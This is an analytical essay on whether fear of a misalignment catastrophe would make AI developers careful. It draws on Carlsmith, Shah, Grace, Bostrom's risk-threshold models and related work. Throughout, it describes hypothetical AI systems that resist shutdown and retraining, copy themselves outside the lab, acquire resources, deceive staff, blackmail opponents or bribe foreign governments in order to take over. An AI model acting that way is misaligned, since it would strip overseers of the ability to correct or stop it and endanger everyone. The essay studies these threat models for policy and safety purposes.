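# Would misaligned AI harm its own developer, and does that make developers careful?

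## What the shared-fate argument says

According to the shared-fate argument, organisations that build advanced AI have a selfish reason not to build a system that would escape human control, because it could cause a catastrophe large enough to harm them along with everyone else. Some people go further and conclude that self-interest alone will stop developers from building such systems. If they are right, regulators need to do much less about this danger than about people who use AI to harm others.

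Two imagined cases show the contrast. In the first, an attacker uses an AI system to break into the control network of a power grid, and he can choose a grid that does not supply his own city. In the second, a new AI system that a laboratory is still testing copies itself to computers outside the building, acquires money and more machines, and blocks the engineers' attempts to shut it off. It pursues an aim that nobody at the laboratory meant to give it. The staff did not choose the victims and have no way to exclude themselves.

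### The terms

The attacker's case is *misuse*, in which a person uses an AI system to cause harm that the person intends. The laboratory's case is *misalignment*, in which the system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes the two by whether the user or the AI system has the bad intent. It treats mistakes separately, as when an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. Real cases can mix these categories. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

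DeepMind's definition of misuse requires the misuser to act against the developer's wishes, so it excludes misuse by the developer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, include that case, since designers could use a system for their own ends, or a government or corporation could force them to misuse it. They also point out that deliberate misuse requires a fairly well-aligned system, because nobody can carry out a plan through a system that will not follow it. A misuser can direct harm at others only while he controls the system, and a laboratory whose system is misaligned has lost that control.

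The shared-fate argument is about misalignment that ends in loss of control and catastrophe. *Loss of control* means that people, including the developer, can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Not all misalignment leads to this. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a system that should send electricity to two towns, but whose flawed objectives lead it to supply only one of them in certain storms. The system is misaligned and may do real damage, but it does not try to resist the people who run it.

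An *accident* is harm that nobody intended. Writers on AI risk have commonly separated misuse from accidents and counted misalignment as an accident. The label is accurate in that the developer didn't intend the harm, but it can wrongly suggest that the system was incompetent. In Carlsmith's account, misaligned behaviour is unintended but competent. A trading program that loses money because it misjudges a share price has the right aim but pursues it badly. A misaligned program is closer to an employee who steals from the company, because it pursues the wrong aim competently.

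The last term is *externality*, a harm that a decision does to people other than the one who makes it. Carbon emissions are the usual example, since an emitter suffers little of the damage and suffers it late. Carlsmith thought that AI might differ importantly, because a large enough failure could badly harm the decision-makers too, in some cases immediately. The shared-fate argument holds that a misalignment catastrophe is not a pure externality, because whoever causes it also suffers some of the harm, though their share can be a very small part of the total.

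### Who "the developer" is

"The developer" here means the organisation that builds the AI, but an organisation does not make choices or suffer harm as a person does. A company can lose money, customers and its licence to operate. Its leaders can lose those and their lives. Staff face the same physical danger as the leaders and usually have less say over what the company releases. A state may own, fund or direct the laboratory, and has its own stake in who gets powerful AI first.

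Carlsmith discusses both commercial and physical harms that might make developers hold back. He cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. He adds that severe enough failures could injure the decision-makers and the people they love. Commercial losses like Boeing's can deter executives who are in no physical danger, so only the bodily harm belongs to the shared-fate argument. When he models the decision to release a system, Carlsmith treats the decision-makers as a single mind, and says he does so for simplicity. People who make the shared-fate argument tend to do the same without saying so. They infer from "this would kill the people at the company" that "the company will avoid it". That inference is safe only if the people who would die make the decision or can sway those who do.

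### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the argument needs four premises.

1. A misalignment catastrophe would reach the developer.
2. The developer values avoiding that catastrophe more than what it gains by deploying the system.
3. The developer's own caution changes the outcome.
4. The developer can recognise the danger in time.

Therefore the developer will not deploy misaligned AI.

Premise 1 concerns whom the catastrophe would hurt, while the other premises concern what people want, what they can bring about and what they know. The conclusion can therefore be false even if premise 1 is true. Drivers can be hurt in their own crashes, but they still speed because arriving sooner seems worth a small risk, and they set out on worn brakes that they have not noticed. Similarly, a developer who is sure that the catastrophe would hurt them too may accept some chance of ruin for a large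 enough prize, expect a rival to build the system anyway, or run tests that a dangerous system passes.

Carlsmith uses "deploy" for the point at which a system leaves the laboratory and gains real influence on the world. He notes that a system might break out during training or testing, which he calls unintentional deployment. The laboratory in the opening case never decided to release anything. To cover that case, the conclusion has to say that a self-interested developer will not *build* a system able to escape. Premise 4 then has to hold earlier, when the developer has less evidence about what it is making.

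If the premises are true of one laboratory, they show only that this laboratory will hold back. To show that nobody will release misaligned AI, they must be true of every organisation able to build it, including the least careful.

### Where the argument comes from

The writers who put the argument most plainly all accepted that it could fail. Rohin Shah, the first author of the 2025 DeepMind paper, gave one of the clearest versions in an August 2019 interview, when he was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. AI Impacts published the transcript as *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). According to its summary, Shah expected the institutions that develop AI to take care because they would lose as much as anyone from human extinction. The interviewers asked whether competition might push developers to build more powerful systems despite safety failures. He thought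 this "somewhat untrue", and rejected the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear threat works because it can hurt the other side, whereas with AI, he said, "if the destruction happens, that affects you too". A country that launches a missile is injured by retaliation rather than by the missile itself. Even if the United States and China both believed that the first to build advanced AI would "win the universe", he expected the risk of extinction to make them much less reckless.

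The best-known wording came about five months later, when Shah summarised the interview in the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of research in the field. He wrote that people would see problems in advance and solve them "because nobody wants to build unaligned AI". He added that racing gives a developer a little more power over the future but slightly raises the risk of extinction, which is a bad trade for each party individually. In the same issue, he summarised an interview in which Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, used a similar premise to make a different point. Christiano argued that even a proof that alignment is impossible would be useful, since no one wants an unaligned system and the proof would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build one.

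Shah's claim that nobody wants to build unaligned AI is hard to deny, but it is less clear what it implies about how developers will act. Carlsmith discusses a designer who thinks a system is quite likely to seek power in unwanted ways and releases it anyway. Carlsmith classes the result as unintended, though he admits that this classification is not especially principled. The designer doesn't want unaligned AI but accepts a risk of it for the sake of something else, so somebody could build unaligned AI even if nobody wants to.

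Shah's optimism rested on more than self-interest. He put the chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans at very roughly 90 per cent, even without extra effort from people who prioritize the long-run future. His main reason was that AI would improve gradually, so systems would first fail in survivable ways and researchers would learn from the failures. He guessed a 70 per cent chance of doom if AI instead went from below human level to far above it within a week. His version of the argument therefore depends most on premise 4. He also said in the newsletter that he would worry more if the danger were real and people still disagreed about it once powerful AI existed.

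Shah's example of researchers fixing problems they notice was fairness. Someone found that AI systems treated groups of people unequally, and a great deal of research followed. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. But an unfair system mostly hurts people outside the company that made it, so while the example is some evidence that researchers respond to problems, it is hardly evidence that they are motivated by fear for their own lives. The 2025 DeepMind paper, with Shah as first author, also calls for wider agreement on safety standards to prevent a possible race to the bottom under competitive pressure. There would be little need for such agreement if self-interest already restrained developers.

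Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, raises the argument as an objection to his own case for concern. If engineers could not stop planes from crashing, he observes, people would stop flying. Developers of unsafe AI might also hold back, and more so as the stakes rise. He compares them to people creating a doomsday virus, each of whom "has a strong incentive to make sure it's not released". He then asks why anyone would deploy a system that will seek power against its designers' wishes. He sees the danger in systems that are useful enough, and behave well enough in testing, to be hard to resist, since nobody would knowingly choose one that already misbehaves openly.

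Elsewhere in the same report, Carlsmith uses the virus as a reason for worry. He writes that a facility storing a virus that could kill nearly everyone would need far higher safety standards than bridges or planes, high enough to survive a nuclear attack, and he finds the human record at high-security biological laboratories and nuclear sites "very far from comforting". Laboratory workers already have a strong motive to keep pathogens contained. The comparison therefore supports premise 1 and part of premise 2, but it doesn't show that a strong motive produces sufficient care. Carlsmith initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

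Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, turned the argument against the idea that AI development is an arms race. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, compares simple games in which two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. In what she calls the suicide race, any building at all destroys everything, so both players lose ten. Her "safety-or-suicide race" sits between them: if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone loses ten, and otherwise the arms-race rules apply. Her rules give a player these expected payoffs:

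| What happens | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the other player builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both players build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, building is the better choice whatever the other player does. In the suicide race it is always the worse choice, so a rival's plans give no reason to join in. With even odds of ruin, each player does best to copy the other. Grace says openly that she made up the numbers, so the table shows only that being in a race is not by itself a reason for a selfish player to hurry. Whether hurrying is in that player's interest depends on how likely ruin is.

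She compares the extreme case to eating sand. People around the world eat almost no sand, without a treaty, because they can see that it is bad for them. If AI were that plainly bad for each person who might build it, good information could achieve most of what coordination would. She adds qualifications that correspond to the argument's premises. Some people are irrational or have unusual values, decision-makers may be committed to a mistaken view of the danger, and the harm may come late enough that a scientist prefers a chance at success now.

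Grace argued in Time in 2023 that one side can, at least in theory, get ahead and win a classic arms race, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself", which can make rushing the losing move. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone on the ice shares a fate, but one person is still tempted to sprint because he trusts himself to do it more carefully than someone else would. She also warned that the players' payoffs can differ from society's. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people, but it can matter a great deal to researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune.

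## Why loss of control reaches the developer and misuse need not

The first premise of the shared-fate argument is that a misalignment catastrophe would harm the developer too. Misuse is supposed to differ because someone who misuses AI can avoid the harm they cause, while a developer who loses control of an AI system cannot. Both claims have exceptions.

### What protects a misuser

The attacker in the power-grid case chooses the aim and the target. He knows when the power will fail, so he can buy a generator in case he has misjudged how the networks connect and the outage reaches him. If the attack begins to spread, he can try to stop it, provided the AI still obeys him.

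If someone uses an AI to attack a city's power grid, the company that built the AI may have offices in the blacked-out city, but only by bad luck, and its risk is about the same as that of any other business there. Others, including the police and the grid's engineers, also work to stop the attacker. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that misuse depends heavily on social conditions, such as who has access to a system and how closely others watch them. They think social arrangements can do little about a sufficiently powerful system that aims to disempower humanity once it is loose. A developer can therefore leave part of the misuse problem to the rest of society, but it can't count on anyone else to contain its own escaped system.

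A developer that misuses its own system is in the attacker's position, with better access to the system than any customer has.

### How loss of control reaches the laboratory

Developers would be safe from a system that has escaped their control only if its unintended aim included some protection for them. This could happen, because alignment comes in degrees and a system might keep a trained reluctance to harm its makers after losing its other restraints. But a company whose training failed to produce the aim it wanted has little reason to trust the same training on this one point. By default, then, the developer is not exempt from harm, though this does not imply that the system would target it.

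The case for the stronger claim starts with the fact that the developer has the weights and the computers they run on, and can retrain the system or shut it down. According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, whose most influential defenders are Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro, some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. A system will not achieve its goal if engineers switch it off or retrain it to pursue something else. The people who can do either are among the first obstacles that a power-seeking system would meet, and most of them work for the developer.

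Carlsmith argues that loss of control differs from an ordinary industrial disaster because a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it, while nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that if people fear an AI will gain the upper hand, and the AI anticipates that they may shut it down, each side may have a reason to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate.

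Although the developer is an obstacle to a misaligned system, its staff would not necessarily be the first to die, because the system could deceive them or work around them. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent system could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it running. Once copies run on machines that the laboratory does not own, the laboratory's off switch matters much less, and a government able to raid data centres may be the larger threat to the system. The developer would still have the skill to train a second system with different aims, so the first would still have some reason to disable the developer. The developer would therefore probably lose power early, though its staff would not necessarily be physically harmed at the same time.

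All of this assumes that a misaligned system would seek power on a large scale, which some philosophers dispute. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer what they regard as the two strongest objections. The first, from a 2024 paper by Sharadin, is that extreme amounts of power do not generally serve a goal better than moderate amounts, and that trying to disempower humanity has downsides too. They reply that the downsides would be small for a system far more capable than people, and that some goals, such as "maximize pleasure", can always use more resources, unlike "have fun tonight", which needs few. The second objection is that training may produce competing habits instead of a single goal to maximize. They answer that a generally capable system would still be able to plan, and that habits selected because they work may include grabbing power. They conclude only that the power-seeking argument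 is credible, and they accept that systems with limited goals, or without general planning, might pose less danger of takeover, so Premise 1 is uncertain too.

A system could also harm its developer without treating it as an obstacle. Rendall and colleagues' most important concern is that a system may harm people as a by-product, for instance by consuming resources they need. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without any malice towards ants. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that an AI that acquires resources will do so in the way that takes the fewest resources, and that if it wants what humans are using, it will take it.

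This kind of harm does not spare the people who built the system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that people need very specific conditions to flourish, so most of the goals an AI might have would be bad for them. The staff of an AI company need the same food, air and temperature as everyone else. Money and location can still protect some people for a while, since a system that bid up the price of electricity or farmland would hurt the poor before it hurt executives.

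The side-effect argument supports premise 1 better because it requires only that the system take enough to affect everybody, not that it single out its developer. The premise is hard to deny for a catastrophe on that scale. It becomes doubtful for a smaller catastrophe that leaves some people comfortable.

### Which kind of alignment self-interest supports

If developers fear for themselves, they have a reason to align their systems, but "align" could mean two things. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, define *direct alignment* as a system pursuing goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the effects on anyone else. *Social alignment* means that the system's goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. By "operator" they mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system, so a developer can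 be one.

They illustrate the difference with two imaginary programmers. Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves race out of the training data to avoid bias. The program picks up on names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, and its decisions are biased anyway. Direct alignment has failed because Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. He learns that it is making politics more polarized and keeps running it. The system does what Mark wants, but social alignment has failed because of its effect on politics.

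Later in the paper, Korinek and Balwit tell Mark's story again, except that this time the polarization dismays him. They count this version as a failure of direct alignment because he gave the system too narrow a goal. The software and its effect on politics are the same in both versions. Only Mark's attitude differs, and his dismay gives him a reason to fix the problem.

Self-interest supports direct alignment, but it supports social alignment only where the harm comes back to the operator. Korinek and Balwit expect creators to concentrate on getting the outcomes they desire, and write that social alignment "may be an afterthought". The exception they allow is a perfectly altruistic operator, who would count harm to others among his own concerns, so that direct alignment would also produce social alignment. Governments can also give even the untroubled Mark a selfish reason to change his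 system, by taxing the damage or letting its victims sue.

A catastrophic loss of control fails both tests because the developer does not get what it wanted and society suffers. Korinek and Balwit list avoiding human extinction among the few goals that almost all of humanity agrees on, and a selfish developer can share that goal without caring about anyone else. The developer's interests diverge from society's when the developer can escape the damage. One respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, observed that "a model may be aligned to its user but not to society". Jonker (2023) complains that AI safety research has left out social alignment, including the effects of systems that are already well aligned in the narrower sense. Fear of a shared catastrophe would do little to correct that neglect.

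A developer usually sells its system to other people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that companies have an incentive to align AI with its users, who pay more for a more useful product, even if this weakens measures against misuse or misalignment. A company may therefore need its AI to obey customers in order to make money, even though its own physical safety depends on keeping control of the AI.

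### How obedience can make misuse easier

A developer that prevents loss of control to protect itself would also make everyone else safer to some extent. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current methods for making AI do what its developers intend probably also raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

Deliberate misuse needs a system that follows instructions, so methods that make AI more predictable and obedient also make it more useful to a misuser. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Somebody who prefers dangerous answers can train for those. In representation engineering, researchers insert patterns into a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more honest, but a different pattern makes it less honest.

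What people can do with these methods depends on their access to the model. Any user can try a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. Retraining requires permission to adjust the model, and changing its internal activity requires its weights. Unless someone steals or publishes the weights, only the developer can use every method. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call misuse by designers the most straightforward scenario.

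*Corrigibility*, a system's acceptance of outside correction, shows the tradeoff most clearly. A developer afraid of losing control has good reason to want it, since engineers can change a corrigible system's goals or switch it off. But a system that accepts any new goal will also accept a malicious one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung draw a related distinction between *static* alignment, where the system's goals match its developer's now, and *dynamic* alignment, where they keep matching as the developer's goals change. Static alignment can turn into misalignment when the developer changes its mind. A dynamically aligned system avoids this problem, but it would also serve a developer who became a tyrant.

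Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their overall judgement speculative and accept that the tradeoff may not always hold. In principle, a system could be aligned with the interests of everyone who matters morally, which would leave no outsiders for it to sacrifice. Partial alignment might also prevent a takeover without giving anyone a tool good enough for catastrophic misuse. They examine only a few techniques and think research on robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, might avoid the problem. Weakening the competition between developers would probably reduce both dangers.

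Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that progress on alignment probably makes the world less safe, because it helps malicious people control AI. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replies that the right comparison is with a world in which AI research continues without that progress. Much of the harm Yum lists, such as surveillance, would become possible either way, and the list leaves out the misalignment catastrophe that alignment is supposed to prevent. This is a good reply to the claim that alignment does more harm than good overall, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't make that claim. They say that a higher risk of misuse is not enough reason to abandon alignment.

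Who benefits from an obedient system matters for the shared-fate argument. A developer that makes its system obedient removes a danger to itself and gains a more useful tool. Outsiders also escape that danger, but they become more exposed to whoever gives the system orders. A purely selfish developer would therefore make its system more obedient to itself than outsiders would choose.

Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models includes a rule that protects outsiders from the developer, though it may weaken the developer's own control. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, reports that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". In *Claude's new constitution*, a discussion of the document on the forum LessWrong, one commenter reported that a number of acquaintances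 preferred simply making models obey orders, a strategy they attributed to OpenAI. They worried that a model with long-term goals of its own could more easily conclude that it had to subvert human oversight for the greater good. Fear of losing control would not lead a selfish company to adopt Anthropic's rule, though a company might adopt it out of moral conviction or a wish for public trust.

### Cases that blur the contrast

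Suppose a person uses AI to design a contagious pathogen and releases it on another continent. This is misuse, but he controls who is harmed for only a few days. Travellers carry the infection onwards, and it may mutate until the vaccine he prepared for himself no longer works. The developer's staff and their families are in danger along with everyone else. For the developer's own safety, how widely the harm spreads therefore matters more than whether a human or an AI intended it. A selfish developer has a personal reason to stop its models from helping to cause pandemics, but no comparable reason to stop them from helping to attack a distant power grid.

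A person can also cause a loss of control on purpose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, says that it would take only one individual to release a capable AI agent without safeguards. ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody instructed to cause harm, achieved nothing, but the paper warns that a more advanced system told to "survive and spread" might copy itself across scattered data centres, steal money to pay for more computing power and blackmail opponents. This begins as misuse, because a person sets the initial aim. Once nobody can recall the agent, however, the person who released it has no better protection from it than the company that built it.

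When someone uses obedient AI to seize power, the developer can gain from the catastrophe. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, has unrestricted access to the company's next AI system and begins using it to consolidate power. A traditional coup needs many human conspirators, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan, whereas AI systems could do much of their work. The same text describes a slower route that nobody has to plan, in which governments come to depend on a company's AI for critical operations and political power passes to whoever controls that AI.

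In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explain how such a lead could become permanent. If growth keeps accelerating, a small initial advantage becomes proportionally larger over time, even when every country or company follows the same growth path. The leaders could use their temporary advantage to seize unexploited sources of power. The shared-fate argument offers no protection here, because the AI works as its operators intend and they expect to benefit. People within "the developer" may also fare differently. The executive may end up ruling a country in which his former engineers have no more rights than anyone else, and a government could force both to hand over the system.

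A misaligned AI that has not yet secured its position might need people's help and offer them something in return. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. If it kept its promise, some people would be better off after a loss of control than before.

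The people a misaligned AI rewards for helping it need not be its developers. A foreign government may be more willing to help, but the laboratory's staff can shut the system down, so their cooperation could be very valuable to it early on. Either way, the helper has to trust a system whose aims differ from his own. He is useful to it while it is weak, but it may no longer need him by the time it is supposed to reward him. Unless the system values keeping promises, or still wants help from others who are watching, he has gained very little. Still, an executive who believes that the AI will spare him has lost his selfish reason for caution, even if he is wrong.

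**People who get what they want.** Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, doubts that the likeliest disasters fit the categories of misuse, misalignment and accident. In her example, Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy and will make the difference between a thriving business and a struggling one. He suspects that if companies keep buying such systems, AI will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles even when the people running them expect climate change to be a catastrophe in the distant future. Eventually the systems put all the universe's resources into keeping 21st-century businesses nominally successful.

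Bob knowingly preferred this outcome to a long and glorious human future in which his business did worse, so it looks like misuse. It is also misalignment, because the strange values that won belonged to the AI. And if lawmakers or the technology's makers never meant to leave such a choice to Bob, it was an accident on their part. Grace calls this "a natural way for the future to be destroyed in an economy".

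Bob is a customer, but the company that sold him the system could reason in the same way. Humans lose control, the aim belongs at least partly to the AI, and nothing in that aim exempts the developer. The developer still escapes harm, because everyone who made the decision dies before the loss occurs. Premise 1 therefore requires both that the AI has aims of its own and that the harm comes while the people who made the decision are still alive.

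The table compares these cases with ordinary misuse and loss of control. To "step aside" means to escape the harm while others suffer it.

| Type of harm | Whose aim | Whom it hits | Can the developer step aside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted misuse, such as a grid attack | The misuser's | The people he picks | Usually, unless it happens to be among the targets |
| Contagious pathogen | The misuser's | Anyone it reaches, perhaps including him | Only with a working vaccine or long isolation |
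| Agent released on purpose | A person's at first, then out of that person's hands | Potentially everyone | Not once it has spread |
| Catastrophic loss of control | The AI's | Potentially everyone; the developer may lose power early | No, unless the AI's aim happens to spare it |
| Seizure of power with obedient AI | The leaders' or the state's | Everyone outside the ruling group | The leaders can, and they gain; their staff may not |
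| Misaligned AI that rewards helpers | The AI's | People it does not need | Only if it is among the helpers and the AI keeps its promise |
| Slow handover, as in Bob's case | The buyers' and the AI's | Mostly later generations | Yes, by dying first |

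## How much risk a self-interested developer would accept

Suppose a misalignment catastrophe would kill everyone who works for the developer, so premise 1 of the shared-fate argument holds in full. Premise 2 still fails if a selfish developer thinks the potential gain is worth the risk.

The simplest case is a single developer who has no rivals, knows how likely the catastrophe is, and cares only about himself. Rivals and mistaken estimates can push a real developer to take more risk than this one would. So if even this developer would risk the catastrophe, it is doubtful that self-interest makes real developers careful.

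### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that deploying the system kills him. Let U₀ be the value he puts on the rest of his life if he never deploys, and U₁ the value if he deploys and all goes well. Death counts as zero. On average, deploying is worth (1 − p) × U₁ to him, so he deploys if

(1 − p) × U₁ > U₀

Rearranging gives his acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which deploying still looks worthwhile:

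threshold = 1 − U₀/U₁

A self-interested developer who expects success to double the value of his remaining life would accept any risk below 50 per cent. If he expects an improvement of only 10 per cent, his threshold is about 9 per cent. He would refuse a 1 per cent risk only if he expected success to improve his life by about 1 per cent or less. The threshold depends only on the proportional improvement he expects, so someone with a wonderful life who expects it to become twice as good would accept the same risk as someone with a poor life who expects the same.

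Shah assumed the gain was small when he called racing a bad trade. A developer who expects a large gain may think racing is a good trade.

### A longer life as the prize

The largest benefit considered in this literature is a much longer life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone alive will die anyway and an aligned superintelligence might cure ageing. His calculation is for the world's present population as a whole, but it also applies to one selfish person because it counts only how long existing people live and how well.

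Bostrom estimates that the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. If superintelligence succeeds, he assumes medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, a person can expect to live another 1,400 years. The threshold is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If success would only raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

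His general formula allows for quality of life as well. Let m₀ be the chance of dying per year before superintelligence and m₁ the chance afterwards. If the chance of dying stays constant, expected remaining life is one divided by that chance, so 0.025 a year gives 40 years. Let q₀ and q₁ be weights for how good a year of life is before and after. Then U₀ is q₀/m₀, U₁ is q₁/m₁, and launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

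p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

For somebody with 40 years left, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these thresholds:

| Years left if all goes well | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The 97 per cent figure depends on valuing a 1,400-year life 35 times as highly as a 40-year one, and most people probably don't, partly because they are impatient. If a person cares 3 per cent less about each year than about the one before, the 40-year life is worth about 18 present years to him and the 1,400-year life only about 33. The highest risk he would accept then falls to about 44 per cent. But impatience can also make people more reckless. Bostrom finds that when life after a successful launch would be much better, an impatient person wants to launch sooner, because waiting postpones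 the better life. Impatience also makes later harms matter less. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who discounts the future may find that the immediate gains from faster growth outweigh later extinction, even if it is certain.

People may also value each extra year less the more years they already have. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately, though the simple model treats it as an even trade. When he includes this reluctance in his calculations, using a typical estimate from health economics, the acceptable risks fall, but not dramatically.

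### What waiting changes

So far we have assumed that the developer must launch now or never. If he can launch later, he may do better to wait while researchers make the system safer, but he might die in the meantime.

In Bostrom's basic timing model, the risk of catastrophe falls at a steady proportional rate r. Waiting a little longer has three effects. The developer enjoys a bit more of his present life, he gains a slightly better chance that the launch will succeed, and he runs the chance m₀ of dying before it happens. These effects balance when the risk has fallen to

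p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

He should launch at once if the risk is already below that level and otherwise wait until it falls to it. With no safety progress, r is zero and the formula gives the same 97 per cent as before, but progress lowers the threshold steeply. The table uses the 40-year and 1,400-year lives and leaves out impatience.

| Fall in risk per year | Highest risk at which to launch | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
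|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years |

The developer waits longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety hardly improves, waiting achieves little, and if it improves very fast, the developer doesn't need to wait long.

A selfish developer who could make his system much safer by waiting a few years would wait, purely for his own sake, which supports the shared-fate argument better than the 97 per cent figure does. But he would launch well before the system was safe by any ordinary standard. A fuller version of Bostrom's model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that he discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, is somewhat averse to risk, and would have a life twice as good after success. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, he would wait 8.4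 years and launch with a risk of about one in five.

Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after a developer has a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help with their work. He calls this a "safety windfall". Later progress would be slower because researchers would solve the easiest problems first. In versions of the model that assume this pattern, the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years. In one scenario, where the system already exists and starts with a 20 per cent risk, the best pause is 1.3 years.

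A selfish developer who followed this plan would be hasty at first and careful later. It would also need a lead over everyone else, because it could pause only until a competitor caught up.

Bostrom also models safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk at that moment. Such a test will usually catch a system with a 90 per cent risk, but it is poor at distinguishing a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The tests still help the developer, who can launch sooner after a run of passes and hold back after failures. They don't help if he has already decided to launch whatever the results.

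### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In the simple model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97 per cent, given the model's assumptions. Bostrom does not present 97 per cent as an acceptable risk, and he writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". The paper leaves the interests of future generations for later work. In the discussion below the online version, he added that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance, though he thinks it may be one part of a more complex view.

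In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls these caveats a "motte-and-bailey tactic", meaning that Bostrom puts forward a bold conclusion and can retreat to a modest one under criticism. He objects that the calculation ignores everyone not yet born and puts well-being in place of what people want. If you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth a chance of living to 1,000, he says, they would think the question mad rather than answer 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step.

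The objections about future people and consent are serious if the question is what society should allow, but they matter much less for predicting what a selfish developer would do, since he does not care about future people or ask for consent. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compared its ethical stance to asking what someone should do if he doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing others. The commenter meant this as a criticism, but it fairly describes the developer the shared-fate argument assumes.

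If executives feel as Häggström thinks most people do, they would not accept even a small risk of dying soon for a chance of living for centuries, and their thresholds would be far below Bostrom's. But he is only guessing how people would respond to such an offer, and they may respond differently once they are old or ill. Executives who have spent their careers trying to build superintelligence also presumably find its benefits easier to believe in than most of the public does.

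### The developer's threshold and humanity's

The developer's interests differ from other people's when it has more to gain than they do, or less to lose. The number of other people who would die does not by itself create a difference. If eight billion people faced the same danger as the developer and stood to gain as much, each would have the same risk threshold, and a selfish choice by the developer would suit them all.

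Suppose, with invented numbers, that success would make an ordinary person's life 5 per cent better and the developer's 50 per cent better. The ordinary person would then accept a risk of up to about 5 per cent, and the developer up to 33 per cent. At any risk between the two, the developer would take a gamble that nearly everyone else would refuse. Bostrom mentions that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory. He also notes that comfortable, secure people have less reason to hurry than those who are old, sick or poor. Most AI executives are comfortable, which should make them more cautious than average, but the prospect of profits and glory makes them less so.

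Future generations create a second gap between a developer's interests and humanity's. A person who never launches superintelligence still dies within decades, but humanity keeps its future unless something kills everyone or permanently ends its prospects. Humanity can therefore wait much longer than any of its members.

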